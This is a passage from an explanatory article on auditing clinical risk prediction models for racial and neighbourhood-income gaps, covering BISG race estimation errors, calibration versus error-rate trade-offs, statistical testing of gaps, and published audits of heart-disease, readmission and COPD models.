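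When an auditor has only each patient's probability of being Black, the estimated false negative rate for Black patients will be wrong if those probabilities are off by a different percentage among the patients a model misses than among those it flags. Suppose 1,000 patients had a heart attack, 150 of them Black, and the model missed 300, including 50 of the Black patients. The true false negative rate for Black patients is 50 ÷ 150, or 33.3%. The auditor estimates this rate by adding up the probabilities. If they total 44 among the missed patients, 6 too few, and the correct 100 among the flagged patients, the estimate is 44 ÷ 144, or 30.6%, which is 2.8 percentage points too low. If the probabilities were instead 4% too low in both groups, the totals would be 48 and 96, and the estimate would be 48 ÷ 144, the correct 33.3%.

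The general formula, for the false negative rate, is:

error in the weighted rate = [F(1 − w)ε − w(1 − F)ε′] ÷ s

Here F is the false negative rate for all patients, w is the weighted rate for the group, and s is the group's true share of the patients who had the event. The average error in the probabilities is ε among missed patients and ε′ among flagged ones. In the example, ε is −6 ÷ 300, or −0.02, and ε′ is zero, which gives [0.3 × 0.694 × (−0.02)] ÷ 0.15, or −0.028.

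An auditor doesn't know ε or ε′, so the method is a sensitivity analysis. The auditor tries a range of plausible values for each and reports the lowest and highest rates that result. The share s can come from published rates of the disease. To include the uncertainty due to chance, the auditor also resamples the patients repeatedly. In most of the paper's simulations, this uncertainty was larger than the error from the probabilities. The simulations suggest that a range of −0.03 to 0.03 is usually enough, but each simulated group made up about half of the patients. If a group makes up only 15% of the patients, an error of 0.03 is a fifth of its size.

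There is also a shortcut that needs no guesses about ε. If the probabilities err in the same direction among missed and flagged patients, the error in the weighted rate can be no larger than:

(1 + w) × |1 − (sum of probabilities ÷ true number in the group)|

The sums are over patients who had the event. In the example, the bound is 1.306 × (1 − 144 ÷ 150), or 5.2 points, and the actual error is 2.8 points. The bound works for false negative and false positive rates, but is too loose to be useful for the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

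The paper's case study is a model that helps decide which women to test for osteoporosis. The researchers rebuilt it from Medicare records and tested it on 100,000 of them. They assumed the race probabilities were off by as much as BISG and BIFSG had been in health insurance data, and then by 5%, 10% and 20% of each group's size. When they assumed that errors in race were unrelated to the model's own errors, some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even when the errors in race were large. In the worst case, where the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the probabilities were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the researchers could no longer tell whether the groups differed. They had to exclude Asian and multiracial women because they had no accurate osteoporosis rates for these groups.

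Wastvedt and colleagues think the uncorrelated case is more realistic because they see no reason why osteoporosis should be related to having an unusual name for one's race or living among people of another race. That seems too optimistic, because the outcome was a recorded diagnosis, which depends on access to a doctor, and the people BISG misclassifies differ in income from others of their race.

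### Whom BISG misclassifies

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared BISG's likeliest race with the race that voters had reported in Florida and North Carolina. The overall error rate was about 15% in both states, but it varied greatly between groups. They also trained a second model, a random forest, to correct BISG's estimates using further facts about voters and their neighbourhoods. These are the shares of each group in Florida that each method put in the wrong group:

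| Reported race | BISG | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Black | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 47.6% |

Among Black voters, errors rose steeply with neighbourhood income. BISG misclassified about half of those in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000 and nearly all in the richest tracts, mostly as White. By contrast, it made the most errors for White voters in the poorest tracts.

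Many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Johnson and Brown. These surnames are weak evidence of race, so BISG relies mostly on the census tract and tends to assign people the race of their neighbours. The tract matters less for Hispanic and Asian people because their surnames are more distinctive. Women are also harder to classify if they took the surname of a husband of another race.

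*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, January 2026) repeated the test in North Carolina and found the same pattern. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest twentieth of ZIP areas to over 65% in the richest twentieth, or 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of median income. With Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, the rise was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06).

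Dasanaike gave the language models a name and a county and asked for a race. On samples with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Gemini was right for 83.8% of voters in Florida and BISG for 68.2%. Gemini recognised 81.7% of the Black voters and BISG 48.8%. Part of Gemini's advantage comes from first names, which BISG doesn't use. Without them, Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0%. BISG was also at a disadvantage because it had only the county, which is much less informative than a tract. The smallest of the six language models, GLM-4.7-Flash, did worse than BISG in Florida, with an accuracy of 62.3%.

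These results are less useful for an audit than they appear. The language models returned a single race instead of probabilities, so an auditor would again have to assign each patient a race, which causes the problems that Chen and colleagues described. A hospital would also have to send patients' names to an outside company or run a model itself. Dasanaike showed that the second option is feasible, since a small model run locally reached 79.7% in Florida, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

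Other successors to BISG also make fewer errors but do not eliminate them. In a test on 981,288 voters, Chalavadi and colleagues' STRATA, which combines names with census data, misclassified 17.8% of non-White voters as White, compared with 28.0% for BISG. Its developers advise against using it for decisions about individuals. Classifying individuals more accurately also does not necessarily improve estimates for groups. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found that machine-learning models consistently beat BISG at classifying individuals but were only about as good at estimating the racial make-up of voting precincts.

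### When the audit covers income and race together

BISG's errors depend on neighbourhood income, so they can create a racial gap in a model whose errors depend only on income. Suppose a model underpredicts by 4 points for everyone in poor tracts and is accurate elsewhere, and that 50 of 100 Black patients and 180 of 900 White patients live in poor tracts. The average underprediction is then 2 points for Black patients and 0.8 for White patients, a gap of 1.2.

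Now suppose BISG labels 40 of the 50 Black patients in better-off tracts as White, but only 10 of the 50 in poor tracts, and labels all White patients correctly. Of the 50 patients labelled Black, 40 are now from poor tracts, and the average underprediction for all 50 is 3.2 points. The average for those labelled White is still 0.8, so the gap doubles to 2.4.

Comparing races separately within poor and better-off tracts removes this false gap, since the model treats everyone in the same kind of tract alike. But the separate comparison can hide a real gap, particularly in richer areas. Suppose another model underpredicts by 5 points for Black patients everywhere and is right for White patients, and the auditor weights by probability:

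| | Better-off tracts | Poor tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 100 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Average probability of being Black, for Black patients | 40% | 80% |
| Average probability of being Black, for White patients | 6.7% | 20% |
| True gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Weighted gap | 1.7 points | 3 points |

In both kinds of tract, the probabilities add up to the right number of Black patients, so checking the totals would not reveal an error. The auditor would still conclude that the racial gap is much smaller in better-off areas, even though it is the same everywhere. If some patients have reported their race, the auditor can compare BISG with their answers within each income group to set the ranges for ε and ε′. Patients who answer may differ from those who don't, so this is a check on the ranges and not a full correction.

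### What broad categories conceal

Even perfect estimates of the six BISG categories would miss some gaps. US health records often code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", for example, so overestimates of risk for one group and underestimates for the other would cancel out in the average.

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested five risk scores on three outcomes, using records of 418,000 emergency department visits that divided patients into 26 groups finer than the broad racial categories. They found meaningful differences in performance that the broad categories had hidden. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that differences within a broad category were often larger than those between broad categories.

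BISG can't recover these finer groups because the census tables it relies on use the broad ones. To check them, an auditor needs patients' own reports of which group they belong to, and enough patients in each group to tell a real gap from chance.

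## How is a gap in prediction error measured and tested?

After grouping patients by tract or probable race, an auditor can compare the model's errors across groups with simple arithmetic. The comparison requires each patient's predicted probability, whether the event happened, and whether the model flagged the patient. Interpreting the results is harder, because the group that appears worse served can change with the measure used, and any two groups will differ a little by chance.

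### Five gaps in one invented clinic

Most audits use some of five measures, calculated separately for each group. Three are already familiar: the mean prediction error, the AUC and the false negative rate. The other two are:

- O/E ratio = number of events ÷ sum of predicted probabilities (above 1, the model underpredicts)
- false positive rate = patients without the event whom the model flagged ÷ all patients without the event

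The gap is the figure for one group minus the figure for the other. For O/E ratios, dividing one by the other is more natural.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 live in the most deprived tracts. The model predicted 216 events in those tracts, and 270 happened. Among the other 8,000 patients it predicted 800, and 800 happened. In the deprived tracts, the model flagged 162 of the 270 patients who had the event and 225 of the 1,730 who did not. Elsewhere, it flagged 560 of the 800 who had the event and 1,080 of the 7,200 who did not. The AUC is 0.84 in the deprived tracts and 0.86 elsewhere.

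| | Most deprived tracts | Elsewhere | Gap (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction error | −2.7 points | 0 | −2.7 points (−4.3 to −1.1) |
| O/E ratio | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 times (1.09 to 1.43) |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
| False negative rate | 40% | 30% | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| False positive rate | 13% | 15% | −2 points (−3.8 to −0.2) |

The O/E ratio for the whole clinic is 1,070 ÷ 1,016, or 1.05, with an interval of about 0.99 to 1.12. A developer who checked only this ratio would find no clear error, because the model is right on average in the neighbourhoods where 80% of the patients live.

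The first two rows describe the same 54 events above the number predicted. The mean error shows how much they matter in practice, since the deprived tracts had 27 more events per 1,000 patients than the model predicted. The ratio is easier to compare between common and rare outcomes, but it can make a small problem look large. For example, an O/E ratio of 1.25 could mean that 1.25% of patients had the event when the model predicted 1%.

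Errors can also cancel out within a group, so *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) treats the calibration plot as the main tool. The plot shows the observed rate at each level of predicted risk, and an auditor can draw one for each group.

### Which measure suits which decision

Calibration matters most when a doctor applies the same threshold to every patient, as with statins, because a score of 10% has to mean the same risk in every tract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes calibration as essential for this use. For a screening test that leads to further checks, it suggests comparing false negative rates. False positive rates matter more when the flag itself leads to something harmful, such as a risky procedure.

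Some decisions need more than one measure. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* examined models that could guide follow-up after bowel cancer treatment. It reported false negative and false positive rates alongside calibration and AUC. The researchers calculated the error rates at a low threshold, a 5% risk of recurrence, because missing a recurrence was the main concern. An auditor should use the threshold that the clinic applies, since a different one would change both error rates.

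A hospital ranks all its patients in one list to fill a limited number of places in a care programme. A good AUC in each group is not enough for this purpose, because underprediction moves patients from deprived tracts down the list even if the model ranks them perfectly among themselves. The mean prediction error is the natural choice for setting a budget or a payment, since it shows how much money a neighbourhood would lack.

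None of these measures shows directly whether using the model does patients any good. For that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure such as net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold for treatment. At a threshold of 10%, the last factor is 1 ÷ 9, so nine unnecessary treatments count as doing as much harm as one necessary treatment does good. One example is a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for ovarian tumours. Among 894 women, it had a high AUC of 0.91 but underestimated the number of cancers, with an O/E ratio of 1.23. Its net benefit at the 10% threshold was still 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 from giving everyone the extensive operation. An auditor can make the same comparison within each group. Comparing net benefit directly between groups would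 be misleading, because a group's net benefit can't exceed its prevalence.

A visible gap in calibration may affect few decisions. Coots, Linn and colleagues built two simple diabetes models in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race was clearly miscalibrated for every racial group. Yet 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models, and most of the others had risks near the threshold, where screening brings little gain or loss. Adding race raised the estimated total benefit by only 0.2%. That estimate depends on a deliberately simple measure of benefit, and the result could differ for a task with larger stakes near the threshold.

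### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In Paulus and Kent's example, a test's labels meant the same risk in two groups, but its error rates differed between them because prevalence differed. During a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, researchers proved that this conflict is general. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS answered, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

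Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the conflict for scores. A short calculation shows why it arises. Let p be a group's prevalence, H the average score of patients who have the event, and L the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated model, the average score of the whole group equals its prevalence:

p = pH + (1 − p)L

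Rearranging gives:

L ÷ (1 − H) = p ÷ (1 − p)

The right-hand side depends only on prevalence. If prevalence differs between two groups, H, L or both must differ too, unless prediction is perfect (H is 1 and L is 0).

In the invented clinic, prevalence is 13.5% in the deprived tracts and 10% elsewhere. Suppose the developer fixes the underprediction, and patients who have the event now get an average score of 28% in both places. By the formula, patients without the event must then average 11.2% in the deprived tracts and 8% elsewhere, even though every score is accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that satisfying all the conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal prevalence.

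Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a matching formula for flags. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Outside the deprived tracts, 560 of the 1,640 flagged patients have the event, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 34%. If a new model had this PPV and a false negative rate of 30% both inside and outside the deprived tracts, its false positive rate would be 21% inside them and 15% outside.

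*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes how a model can sometimes meet both requirements if calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the yes-or-no decisions based on them. By Chouldechova's formula, however, the PPV would still differ between the groups, so a flag would indicate a different risk in each.

### Are unequal error rates a fault?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are poor evidence of an unfair model, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group. If many people in one group have risks just below the threshold, some of them will have the event and count as missed. A group whose risks are mostly very high or very low will have fewer missed cases. The error rates then differ even though the scores are right and the threshold is the same for everyone.

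Coots, Goel and colleagues applied this to lung cancer screening. They used an established risk model and its recommended threshold of 2%, the level at which a scan's expected benefits equal its drawbacks. They then worked out which thresholds would bring every group's false negative rate to about 15%.

| | False negative rate at the 2% threshold | Threshold for a rate of about 15% |
|---|---|---|
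| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

With the new thresholds, some Hispanic and Asian people would get scans expected to do them more harm than good, for example through false alarms that lead to biopsies. Some Black people who could expect to benefit from a scan would not get one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also showed that a developer can equalise false positive rates by making a model worse. Using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, they averaged the scores of Black defendants with different risks, and increased the averaging until the false positive rates of the two races matched. This lowered the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, only slightly better than chance.

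The objection is persuasive where the scores are right for each group, but an audit can't assume they are. If the lung cancer model underestimates risk for Hispanic people, part of the 44% comes from a fault in the model. In the invented clinic, the model is miscalibrated in the deprived tracts. Prevalence is also higher there, which usually lowers the false negative rate, so different distributions of risk are unlikely to explain the 40%.

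Good calibration is not enough either. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code. If people of different races default equally often within each ZIP code, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people in poor areas. Similarly, a health model that gave every patient the average risk of their tract would have an O/E ratio of 1 in every tract but would be useless for finding the sick patients within a tract.

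Others accept the mathematics but still want error rates in the report. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial, but add that it may still be important to know that the other conditions fail. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a fixed penalty to everyone rated high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, the average penalty differs between groups by the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. The same reasoning applies when a flag brings help, such as a follow-up call. Whatever its cause, the 10-point gap in the clinic then means that 27 more of the 270 patients in deprived tracts go without a call than if the model missed 30% of them.

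Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider it critical to report results by group, but call equal performance an unreliable test of fairness when the data reflect real differences in health. They suggest that the auditor also recalculate the error rates after giving some test patients more weight, so that the two groups have the same mix of ages and illnesses. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix accounts for it. Reweighting doesn't fix an audit whose records leave out some kinds of patient, because the correction then depends on assumptions about who is missing.

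A sensible audit therefore reports gaps in both calibration and error rates. If calibration differs between groups, the scores are wrong for at least one of them. A gap in error rates shows which groups more often go without needed care or get care they don't need, but auditors need to do further checks before attributing it to the model.

### How much of the gap is chance?

A quick 95% interval for an O/E ratio, if patients' outcomes are independent, is:

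O/E ± 1.96 × √O ÷ E

For the deprived tracts, the interval is 1.25 ± 0.15, or 1.10 to 1.40. If the clinic were a tenth of the size, with 27 events and 21.6 expected, the ratio would be the same but the interval would run from 0.78 to 1.72. The auditor then couldn't rule out that the model was right, or even that it overpredicted. For a group whose ratio is near 1, an interval of ±0.1 requires about 384 events. The number of events matters more than the number of patients, so audits of rare outcomes need very large groups. In the third article of a series on model evaluation, Riley and colleagues advise calculating the sample size for the specific model and setting instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

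A small audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the model is fair. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, therefore marks groups below a minimum size as untested and reports the smallest gap the data could have detected. To show that no important gap exists, an auditor can use an equivalence test. The auditor first decides how large a gap would matter, then checks that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. In a very large audit, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

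Patients in the same tract also tend to resemble each other in ways the model doesn't capture, perhaps because they share a clinic or a source of pollution. Fifty patients from one tract therefore provide less information than fifty from different tracts. If each tract has m patients and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 2,000 patients live in 40 tracts, with 50 in each. A within-tract correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance and widens the interval for the O/E ratio to about 1.04 to 1.46. With a correlation of 0.05, the interval is about 0.97 to 1.53, which includes 1, so the evidence of underprediction is no longer clear.

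The auditor can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tracts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The interval is unreliable if there are few tracts or if one has a large share of the patients. The effective number of tracts is the square of the total number of patients divided by the sum of the squared patient counts of the individual tracts. For one tract with 1,000 patients and 20 tracts with 50 each, the effective number is only 3.8.

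Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the model has no gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect. *KAISEN* uses a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports. It tests error rates by shuffling the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

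*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents tests for large collections of overlapping groups. An auditor can use them to test whether a group's error exceeds the target by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 points, and so ignore gaps too small to matter.

### The 0.8 to 1.25 rule

Many researchers treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable and anything outside that range as a problem. The rule comes from US employment regulations. If an employer selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The software package *fairmodels* (2021) extends the rule to every measure by default and uses the inverse of 0.8, which is 1.25, as the upper limit.

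Health researchers have adopted the rule too. For *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, the clinical leaders planning to introduce the model agreed in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias. The researchers also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 1.11. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* used the same 0.8 to 1.25 limits in an Australian hospital.

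The regulation concerns how often an employer selects people and has no special connection with medical risk. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises the regulation's use in algorithmic fairness for this reason. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* uses the rule to make its results comparable with other work, but stresses that even in employment the rule only marks the start of an investigation.

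The rule also gives contradictory answers depending on whether missed or caught events are counted. In the invented clinic, the model misses 40% of events in the deprived tracts and 30% elsewhere, a ratio of 1.33, which fails. It therefore catches 60% and 70%, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. The O/E ratio of 1.25 is exactly at the limit, and its interval extends well above and below it. A ratio outside the limits is a reasonable cause to look closer, but a margin based on the consequences for patients is a better way to judge a model.

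### Where a model errs, and for whom

Comparing neighbourhoods or races one at a time can miss errors that affect only some patients in each group, and no auditor can check every combination of age, illness and address. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit that finds groups of similar patients in the data, called pockets, and tests the model in each.

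The audit splits the data at random, with 40% for building a model if one is needed, 30% for finding pockets and 30% for testing. To find the pockets, it trains a random forest, a program made of hundreds of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each tree sorts patients using a series of questions, such as whether they have diabetes. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final group. Most of the questions help predict the outcome, so irrelevant differences between patients have little influence. A second, simpler method detects errors that follow one strong predictor. Neither method uses race or the audited model's errors to form the pockets, so the same pockets can be used to audit several models.

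The researchers then fix the pockets and assign the test patients to them. For each pocket, they calculate the mean prediction error and the gap between two demographic groups. In their health audits, they test a gap only if each group has at least 100 patients in the pocket and, for a yes-or-no outcome, at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. When patients come from different hospitals, each group must also have at least 15 hospitals, with an effective number of at least 10, and no single hospital may supply more than 20% of the patients. They report pockets that don't meet these requirements as untested.

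Simultaneous intervals allow for many tests by aiming to keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%. A computer generates thousands of random versions of the test data in which the model has no error on average. For each version, it records the largest error in any pocket, relative to that error's standard error. The largest of many chance errors is usually bigger than a single one, so the cut-off is higher than 1.96 and the intervals are wider.

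The audit separates two reasons for a gap between groups. The model may err for everyone with a certain illness, and that illness may be more common in one group. Or the model may err differently for similar patients from the two groups. In an invented example where both happen, 50% of patients in deprived tracts have several chronic illnesses, compared with 20% elsewhere. The model underpredicts for these patients by 8 points in the deprived tracts and by 6 points elsewhere, and its predictions are accurate for everyone else.

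- Average underprediction in deprived tracts: 50% of 8 points, or 4.0 points
- Average underprediction elsewhere: 20% of 6 points, or 1.2 points
- Part of the gap from concentration: (50% − 20%) × 6 points, or 1.8 points
- Part of the gap among similar patients: 50% × (8 − 6) points, or 1.0 point

Most of this 2.8-point gap would disappear if the developer corrected the model for chronically ill patients everywhere. The remaining 1 point is caused by something that differs between neighbourhoods, such as access to care.

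In simulations, the researchers planted errors and compared the pockets their audit found with other ways of grouping patients. When the error affected one demographic group, the audit located it better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the error affected everyone with certain features, the audit beat all the available alternatives in 12 of 15 scenarios if the error was smaller, but in only 8 of 15 if it was larger. The audit did poorly when the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome. In that case, a method that searched directly for the model's errors did much better.

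False alarm rates were mostly near or below 5%. The main exception was the test for errors affecting everyone, which raised an alarm in 9.1% of simulations without any error when patients came from 150 clusters of unequal size. Patients in census tracts are grouped in a similar way, so a neighbourhood audit would probably need a stricter cut-off.

The researchers then audited the care-management algorithm, which predicted cost as a stand-in for need. They used 48,784 synthetic records based on the original patients, and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36, but the predictions were wrong in all five groups identified by the random forest. The algorithm underpredicted by 0.78 conditions among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the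 records, and overpredicted by 0.19 to 0.72 in the four healthier groups.

The score underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap came from concentration, since 49% of Black patients' records were in the underpredicted pocket, compared with 33% of White patients'. A gap also remained among similar patients and was largest in that pocket, at 0.61 conditions. But the pocket is broad, and if its Black patients were sicker than its White patients, some of the gap within it would also come from concentration. The simpler set of pockets suggests this could matter, because the score predicted 4.3 conditions for the sickest 3% of patients, who had 7.7.

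The same study shows how quickly samples become too small when patients are divided into pockets. The researchers built a readmission model for patients with diabetes and tested it on 29,782 hospital stays. The overall gap between Black and White patients was close to zero, with an interval of −1.8 to 1.5 points. Only 20 of the 37 pockets had enough patients to compare by race, and none of those showed a clear gap. But just 9% of Black patients' stays were in pockets where the data could rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

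## What have audits by neighbourhood found?

Most audits have found larger errors in deprived neighbourhoods than in affluent ones. Others found no clear gap, and in several audits the result depended on the measure of error or the deprivation index.

### Underprediction of heart disease

An early audit in 2017 tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which American heart guidelines then recommended for estimating a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Jarrod Dalton and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic used the records of 109,793 patients who had a cholesterol test there between 2007 and 2010. They mapped the patients' addresses to census tracts and built an index of neighbourhood disadvantage for north-eastern Ohio. They then looked for each patient's first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death within four years, according to Healio's *Socioeconomics may be bigger driver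 of atherosclerotic CVD risk than previously thought* (2017).

The equations were accurate for patients from affluent areas. In the interview *Cardiovascular Prediction Tool Underestimated Risk In Poor Socioeconomic Groups*, Dalton (2017) says that events in disadvantaged areas happened at up to two or three times the predicted rate. If events happen at twice the predicted rate (an O/E ratio of 2), a patient scored at 4% has a true risk of about 8%, which is enough to change the advice about a statin.

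The researchers also found that the equations explained 10% of the variation in event rates between tracts, while the disadvantage index explained 32%. This shows that the equations, which rely on clinical facts such as blood pressure, miss much of what makes some places sicker than others. The index isn't a better guide for a doctor, though, because it can't distinguish between residents of the same tract.

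The exact size of the underprediction is less certain. It depends partly on how the researchers scaled the equations' ten-year predictions down to match a much shorter follow-up. The patients also came from a single health system.

*Socioeconomic status and modification of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction* (Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) later tested the same equations on data from 9,782 people in four American communities and found a less regular pattern. Neighbourhood deprivation affected the equations' accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. In one band of predicted risk, events were 1.65 times as common in deprived neighbourhoods. The study had fewer than a tenth as many people as the Cleveland audit and split them into several bands of risk, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

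Neither result necessarily applies to PREVENT, the equations' successor. PREVENT leaves out race and has an optional version that includes the deprivation of the patient's ZIP code, as *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* describes.

### When measures of error disagree

The Maryland readmission figures from Wang and colleagues come from a larger audit of 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. It covered three tools: LACE, the Medicare agency's formula, and a version of the HOSPITAL score that left out two blood tests missing from the data. The researchers ran the Medicare formula with its published coefficients and again after retraining it on half of each state's medical patients.

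They compared patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes with everyone else, and Black patients with White ones. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means a lower rate for low-income or Black patients.

| Tool and state | False negatives, by income | False positives, by income | False negatives, by race | False positives, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | −6 | +4 | −10 | +5 |
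| LACE, Florida | −6 | +4 | −11 | +5 |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | −6 | +3 | −7 | +2 |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | −7 | +2 | −12 | +2 |
| Medicare formula, Maryland | −6 | +6 | −10 | +11 |
| Medicare formula, Florida | −6 | +4 | −18 | +13 |
| Retrained formula, Maryland | −3 | +3 | −5 | +4 |
| Retrained formula, Florida | −5 | +4 | −13 | +8 |

In every row, the tool missed a smaller share of readmissions among low-income and Black patients but raised more false alarms. It also misclassified a larger share of these patients overall, by 2 to 4 points for income and 1 to 8 points for race. The tools therefore look worse for richer patients if a hospital focuses on missed readmissions, but better for them if it counts all errors. Both gaps would be expected if a sicker group gets higher scores, so neither is good evidence of a fault.

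Comparing predicted with observed rates is more informative. In Florida, the Medicare formula with its published coefficients predicted a readmission rate of 10.4% for low-income patients and 10.2% for others. The observed rates were 16.0% and 13.6%, so the formula underpredicted by 5.6 percentage points for low-income patients and 3.4 for others. It underpredicted by 6.3 points for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. These comparisons are as rough as the one for Maryland, but they suggest that the formula underestimates risk more for low-income and Black patients, even though it misses a smaller share of their readmissions.

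Wang and colleagues also report worse calibration for Black and low-income patients, but their evidence is weak. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For every tool, state and group, their Brier scores equal the share of patients classified wrongly, to two decimal places. A Brier score equals that share when it is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, so these scores probably only repeat the overall error rates.

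Retraining the formula on local data raised its AUC in Maryland from 0.66 to 0.74 and roughly halved most of the gaps there. Retraining helped less in Florida, where the racial gap in false negatives was still 13 points.

The racial gaps also varied between hospitals, so a state average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The gaps tended to shrink as the share of Black patients rose, and in Florida hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed. A small gap was not a sign of good care, because in Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, patients of both races had above-average readmission rates.

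Each month, Scotland's public health agency scores about 80% of the population on their risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors use the scores to decide which patients to review. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) audited the version in use since 2012 on the records of 4.3 million people. It compared the most deprived fifth of areas with the least deprived fifth, and also looked at age, sex, ethnicity, and rural and island residence.

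The score was generally well calibrated in all these groups, probably partly because deprivation is one of its inputs. But false positives and false negatives varied widely between groups. Thoma and colleagues calculated these error rates differently from Wang and colleagues, defining the false negative rate as the share of people with scores below a threshold who were admitted or died. This rate, too, can differ between groups even when every score is right.

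In Glasgow, a model missed more deaths in deprived areas than in affluent ones, the reverse of the gap in the American readmission tools. Burns, Cushing and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Supporting long-term condition management*. It predicts death within 12 months for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The team developed it on the records of about 57,500 patients and compared its performance across tenths of the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation, which ranks postcodes. The model flagged a larger share of patients in affluent areas, so it caught more of the deaths there but also raised more false alarms.

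The two most deprived tenths supplied 55% of the training records, so poorer patients were not a minority in these data. Age may explain part of the gap. The model flagged far fewer patients under 65, so if patients in deprived areas were younger, it would have flagged fewer of them even with accurate scores. Burns and colleagues do not report a comparison of patients of the same age, or calibration for each tenth.

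The gap also depended on the threshold. When the model flagged everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, the share of deaths it caught differed only slightly between the tenths, but the difference grew at thresholds of 40% and 50%. The team chose 25% partly for this reason and partly because the clinic could review everyone flagged. They had also tried a training method designed to equalise performance between groups, but it made the model worse overall.

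### When the deprivation index changes the answer

Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, tested dementia models against three measures of deprivation. They used two groups from Olmsted County, Minnesota: 3,041 participants in a study of ageing and 19,572 people from the county's linked medical records. In each group, they trained four kinds of model to use five years of records to predict whether a person would get a dementia diagnosis in the next year.

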